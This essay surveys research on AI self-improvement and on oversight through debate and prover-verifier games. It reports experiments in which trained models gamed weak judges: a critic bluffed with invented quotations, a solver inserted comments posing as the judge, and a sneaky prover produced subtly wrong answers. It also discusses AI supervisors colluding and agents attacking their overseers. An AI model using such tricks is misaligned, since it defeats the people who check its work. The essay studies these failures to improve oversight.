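A speed-up of 1.4 or even 5 times would matter much more if better AI then produced still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when that process would become self-sustaining, by which they mean that progress keeps accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

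$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term compares how fast algorithms improve, $g_A$, with how fast research effort grows, $g_R$. Each has grown roughly threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, measures how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rises as algorithms improve. Its estimated value is about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. The middle term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, measures how much each extra point adds to research effort, and it is the least certain of the three.

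If each point adds about 15% to research effort, then 0.065 points add about 1%. The original 1% improvement then produces enough extra effort to keep progress at the same rate. More than 15% per point would make progress accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has in fact raised engineers' productivity by around 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the gain would have had to be roughly tenfold.

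This calculation is very rough. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and faster engineering doesn't speed up all research equally. The survey also comes from a report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the score is for Opus 4.8. But an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity had grown only 1.5-fold over the first eight points and reached fourfold by the end, each of the last eight points would have added about 13%, which is much closer to the threshold. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

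Others think the threshold may be within reach once AI can do all the research. Eth and Davidson argue that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, which would put the first quantity above 1. They accept that limited computing power for experiments and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress, but think developers could find ways around both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Both results assume a level of automation that hasn't been reached yet.

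Rivalry could speed up research without making it self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. If each improvement leads to another 0.8 times as large, the improvements shrink and their total comes to five times the first. If the number is above 1, later improvements grow. In the paper's simplest model, making research more productive in general speeds up progress without changing this number. A better training method based on contests might likewise make every new model arrive sooner without causing runaway growth.

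Rivalry would change the number itself only if it made AI research benefit more from each improvement in AI. This might happen if better models were also better at competing against their successors and setting problems for them. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible limits on progress, and mention that AI systems could help design future training environments. But the closed loops tested so far levelled off or got worse, and running rivals takes computing power that a laboratory could use for other experiments.

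Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how much recent progress came from AI systems competing with each other. A laboratory could find out more by training two copies of one of its largest models, one against rivals that keep learning and the other on the laboratory's best fixed set of problems, and then testing both on tasks that neither had practised. The two copies would need equal computing power, with the rivals' use counted in the first copy's total. The experiment would need the largest models because the published comparisons cover only small ones.

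## Does rivalry between AI systems make oversight harder or easier?

Oversight is people's ability to understand, check and correct what an AI system does. Rivalry makes oversight harder when it produces skills and tricks that nobody planned for, but easier when one system gains by exposing another's mistakes, because the first system then does part of the checking.

### Skills that are not on the test

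A developer who chooses every training task has at least a rough list of what a model may learn, and can write tests for it. Competition makes that list less reliable. OpenAI's researchers expected no new strategies in hide-and-seek once the hiders learned to lock away the ramps, so tests written at that point would not have covered the seekers' later discovery that they could ride on boxes. A system can also have an excellent record despite a serious weakness, as KataGo did, and a model distilled from a competitor's may have its abilities without its safeguards.

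A system can also improve faster than evaluators can test it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players within three days. If evaluating such a system took two weeks, the results would describe a version the developer had already replaced. The developer could pause training until the evaluation finished, but a company that fears a competitor has a reason to keep training.

### When deception wins

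A contest rewards any tactic that wins, including bluffing in poker, where it does no harm. Deception is more dangerous when AI systems compete to convince a judge, because a false claim that the judge believes is rewarded as much as a true one.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to act as both a solver, which answers a maths problem, and a critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. When the researchers weakened the judge further, by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, it was easy to sway, and the critic learned to bluff. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis.

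Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. In runs with the stronger judge, one critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was still rewarded only for defeating the solver. It ended up nitpicking just like a critic instructed to attack.

Competition can also remove the text that an overseer would read, as when SPIRAL's model stopped writing out its reasoning before each move.

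### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Even without deception, people may not understand why a strategy works. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether teaching can close this gap. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so some of its ideas might be new to people.

The researchers looked for these ideas in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes as it turns a position into a move. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers, and searched for directions associated with particular plans. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

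Four grandmasters took part, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each tried a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The published percentages and puzzle totals imply the counts in brackets.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
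| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

The grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the concepts and 24 afterwards. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, AlphaZero provoked a small pawn move that made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards.

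The lesson failed to teach another concept, which involved playing for space and active pieces while behind in material, even at some risk to the king. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps out of habit.

The study had no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles may explain some of the improvement. It counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The most important limitation for oversight is that the researchers taught only concepts that another program had been able to learn, so the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Even with this selection, some of the world's best players missed more than half of the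 new puzzles. An overseer who isn't an expert in the system's field would probably do worse.

### What tests of a single system miss

Some failures arise only when several AI systems interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, systems share a goal but fail to achieve it, as can happen when two self-driving cars trying to avoid a crash swerve the same way. In conflict, systems cause damage by pursuing different goals. Collusion is cooperation at someone else's expense, as when the pricing programs learned to keep prices high. Testing those programs against fixed prices would not have revealed their strategy, because it depended on a rival that reacted.

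The report's case studies include coordination failures in driving, falsehoods that spread through networks of AI systems, and agents that attack, unprompted, the agents overseeing them. Its risk factors include selection pressures and network effects. An overseer can look for such problems by testing systems together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty systems make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

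### How debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using rivalry to help the overseer. In their method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question in a zero-sum game, and a person or weaker model decides which is right. Each debater can break its case into smaller claims and challenge the other's claims, until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

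*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to some software, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first AI defends the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step that calls a function from a shared library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. The first AI now has to defend only a claim about which version is installed, which the judge can check without reading the rest of the code.

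This saves work because, if the reasoning is valid, a false conclusion must rest on at least one false claim. Suppose every claim rests on ten smaller ones, and the argument is four levels deep. There are 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge has to check only one of them if the debate follows a single disputed claim down each level. A dishonest debater therefore depends on the opponent failing to pick a false claim.

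Irving and colleagues also proved a mathematical version of this. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a judge who works in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the problem's size, even if solving them takes extremely long. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has.

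### Do debates help judges find the truth?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for different answers over three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

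| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In debate, the extra persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. This supports the idea that telling the truth is easier than lying when an equally capable opponent can reply.

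However, the debaters helped partly by providing evidence that the judge couldn't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it brought little or no advantage on the other tasks.

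A consultant that must argue for the wrong answer half of the time is a poor adviser, so it is not very impressive that debate beats it. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the AI choose which answer to argue for. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the AI chose the right or wrong answer. Compared with consultancy, the judge in debate did a little worse when the AI chose correctly but was much better at catching wrong choices.

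A more recent experiment helps explain the mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed. The judge could see the whole problem and was scored out of 100 on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points with the main instructions. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

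Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

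### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgements that people made about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

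| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Groups of people, debate, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate corrected many of the false beliefs, while consultancy didn't. But even after the debate, people who judged alone did only slightly better than the 50% they would have got by guessing between the two statements. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

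The results for language models give reason for caution about automating the judge. Debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate, though the decline could be due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, which left them less room to improve but can't explain a decline.

### What happens when models train on debates

All of these experiments used models that hadn't been trained for the contest. Training makes the judge's job much harder, because a trick that fools the judge once becomes more likely the next time. The solver-and-critic experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths problems whose answers the researchers knew but didn't use in the debate rewards.

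The judge evaluates each solution eight times. If it accepts the solution six times, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a comparison run without a critic, the solver learned other ways to get its solutions accepted, such as inserting comments written to look like the judge's own. It did this in about 90% of its answers after 30% of the training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The reward kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

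With a critic, the share of correct answers peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers, which removes the need for a judge, reached 77.3%. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the two:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}\approx 0.45$$

The higher peak is a modest gain. The stability matters more, because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. But debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training examples taught the model to solve problems.

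The contest also needed a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver also gave more correct answers while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

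When the judge was weaker, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the difference. This seems to contradict Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals don't help, but their models weren't learning, so they couldn't develop the bluffs that a rebuttal can expose.

### Arguments too long to refute

A dishonest debater can break a simple question into so many difficult claims that its opponent can tell there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

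Suppose one step of a 20-step argument is false, and neither debater can tell which. If the honest debater has to name the false step, it can only guess and will be wrong 95% of the time.

One answer, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier work on "doubly-efficient debate", is to require the whole argument in a form that people can check. An honest debater can then win without vastly more computing power than its opponent. But this gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive. In the programming example, the code's author would have to document how and why every part works.

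Brown-Cohen and colleagues now propose different roles. A prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. An estimator then gives the probability that each is true, without having to find a mistake. The prover has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example, the estimator can give each step a probability of 95%. The prover doesn't know which step is false either, so it can't reliably show that any estimate is wrong. If the conclusion needs all 20 steps, and the estimates are treated as independent, its probability is only

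$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can win against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation.

The method also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose all 20 steps are true, but the estimator gives each a probability of 98%. No single estimate is far wrong, so the prover gains little by disputing one, yet together they reduce the conclusion's probability to 67%. The method therefore rejects even a true claim unless it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the estimates. In programming, the author might provide many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one of them matter less.

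An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error, but the result is still theoretical. It shows that good strategies exist under certain assumptions, but not that training would find them.

### Answers written for a weaker checker

A developer can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, showed why this might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate but started to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

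In a prover-verifier game, a large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The prover has a "helpful" role, in which it should convince the verifier with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" role, in which it should do so with wrong ones. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for that problem and role, the prover's reward is

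$$R = \begin{cases} sV' & \text{if } V' > 0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the solution suits the role and $-1$ if it doesn't. A wrong solution with $V' = 0.8$ earns $+0.8$ in the sneaky role and $-0.8$ in the helpful one. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from the original model and all the earlier provers, so it doesn't learn only the latest tricks.

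The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people could check its solutions as easily as those of the starting model. But it remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". A company racing a competitor might not want to accept the lower accuracy.

The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of the later flaws, though the researchers warn that this part of the study may be flawed. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong answers. Developers could use it to train better critics, but they would need to keep it under control.

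To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new attackers that shared no weights with the helpful prover. After the initial round, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Two of the attacks could still beat smaller verifiers, pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's computation, until round 4.

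Training went badly when the verifier was even smaller, and when it was as large as the prover. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a very similar model. This is a problem for any plan to supervise AI systems with copies of themselves. The method also needs known answers for training, so nobody has yet shown that it works on problems without them, where people need it most.

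### Judges, collusion and readable contests

Both methods depend on the judge's accuracy. If the winner of a debate earns 1 and the loser 0, and the judge picks the true side with probability $p$, then arguing for the truth earns $p$ on average and arguing for a falsehood earns $1-p$. The advantage of arguing for the truth is therefore $2p-1$. People who judged alone in Carro and colleagues' study were 57.6% accurate, which makes that advantage only 0.15. If accuracy is below 50%, training rewards arguing for the falsehood.

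A judge who is right more than 50% of the time on average isn't enough either, because training steers the debaters towards the judge's mistakes. More judges can help if they make different mistakes. With five independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. But none of the language-model panels Carro and colleagues tested was significantly more accurate after debate, even with more judges, perhaps because the models share many of the same mistakes. Discussion could also make panels less accurate. On panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

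For debate to help oversight, the systems also have to keep competing. A single debate is zero-sum, so it gives them no incentive to collude. This protection weakens if they can also earn rewards outside the debate, or if both are copies of a model with goals besides winning.

Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested something like collusion by telling the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to defend them as correct to the weakened judge. Training for opposing rewards overcame the solver's instructions, and the solver ended up about as accurate as in an ordinary debate. But the critic kept bluffing and misled the judge more often. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a written instruction is probably much easier to override than an aim a model has learned in training.

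Collusion would be especially serious among AI supervisors. Suppose two supervisors each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful actions get past both. If they are copies with the same blind spots, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second adds nothing. If they cooperate with the system they supervise, they can let everything through. A developer could use supervisors from different model families, reward each for finding problems the others missed, and plant known faults to see whether they report them.

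Finally, people need to be able to inspect the contest. A debate in ordinary language is easier to follow than a series of game moves, but people can read it without understanding it. Anyone can replay AlphaZero's games, yet even grandmasters struggled to understand why it made its moves.

### Keeping people in the loop

Debate gives people the role of judge, but Weston and Foerster (2025), two Meta researchers, want people to do more. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they argue against AI systems that improve themselves without people, and they count self-play and models that set their own problems as examples. They propose "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems do AI research together, from choosing problems to designing and running experiments and analysing errors. They say people should also learn from the AI, much as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero.

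This would give people more chances to notice problems and change direction than they would have if they only judged finished answers. Weston and Foerster also claim that co-improvement is faster, because AI systems aren't yet mature enough to do the research alone, and people and AI are good at different things. They suggest measuring how well models collaborate on research and training them to do it better, as developers already do for coding.

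Their paper argues for a goal and reports no experiments. Its claim about safety is more convincing than its claim about speed. By Amdahl's law, any work that people keep doing at their present pace limits the overall speed-up. As AI systems take over more tasks, keeping people involved may therefore slow a developer down, and a competitor could gain by leaving people out. People can also remain formally involved without understanding what they approve.

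### What an overseer could ask for

An overseer could ask for the records of the contests, including the transcripts, the judge's reasoning, and which version of each system took part. In the run without a critic, the rising reward made the training look successful, but almost any sample of transcripts would have shown the solver posing as the judge. Finding rarer tricks requires reading more transcripts. A trick that appears in 1% of contests has about a 95% chance of appearing in a random sample of 300, though the reader still has to recognise it.

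The overseer could also ask for tests against unfamiliar opponents from separate training runs and, where possible, different model families. Some of the opponents should be people. The overseer needs to know how much effort went into each attack, because finding no successful attack means much less after 8,000 training steps than after 800,000.

Overseers need to repeat these tests during training, including some problems whose answers they know and the system has never practised. Kenton and colleagues (2026) also tested saved versions of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both sides improved at first but seemed to stop by about 40% of the way through. Win rates between solvers and critics from the same point in training would not have shown this.

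Choosing when to test is difficult because new strategies arrive unevenly. In hide-and-seek, the hiders needed only about 10 million games to learn to counter the ramps, so an overseer who tested every 75 million games could have missed that stage. It would be safer to add tests whenever results against saved opponents change suddenly, and to keep enough old versions to examine what happened between tests.
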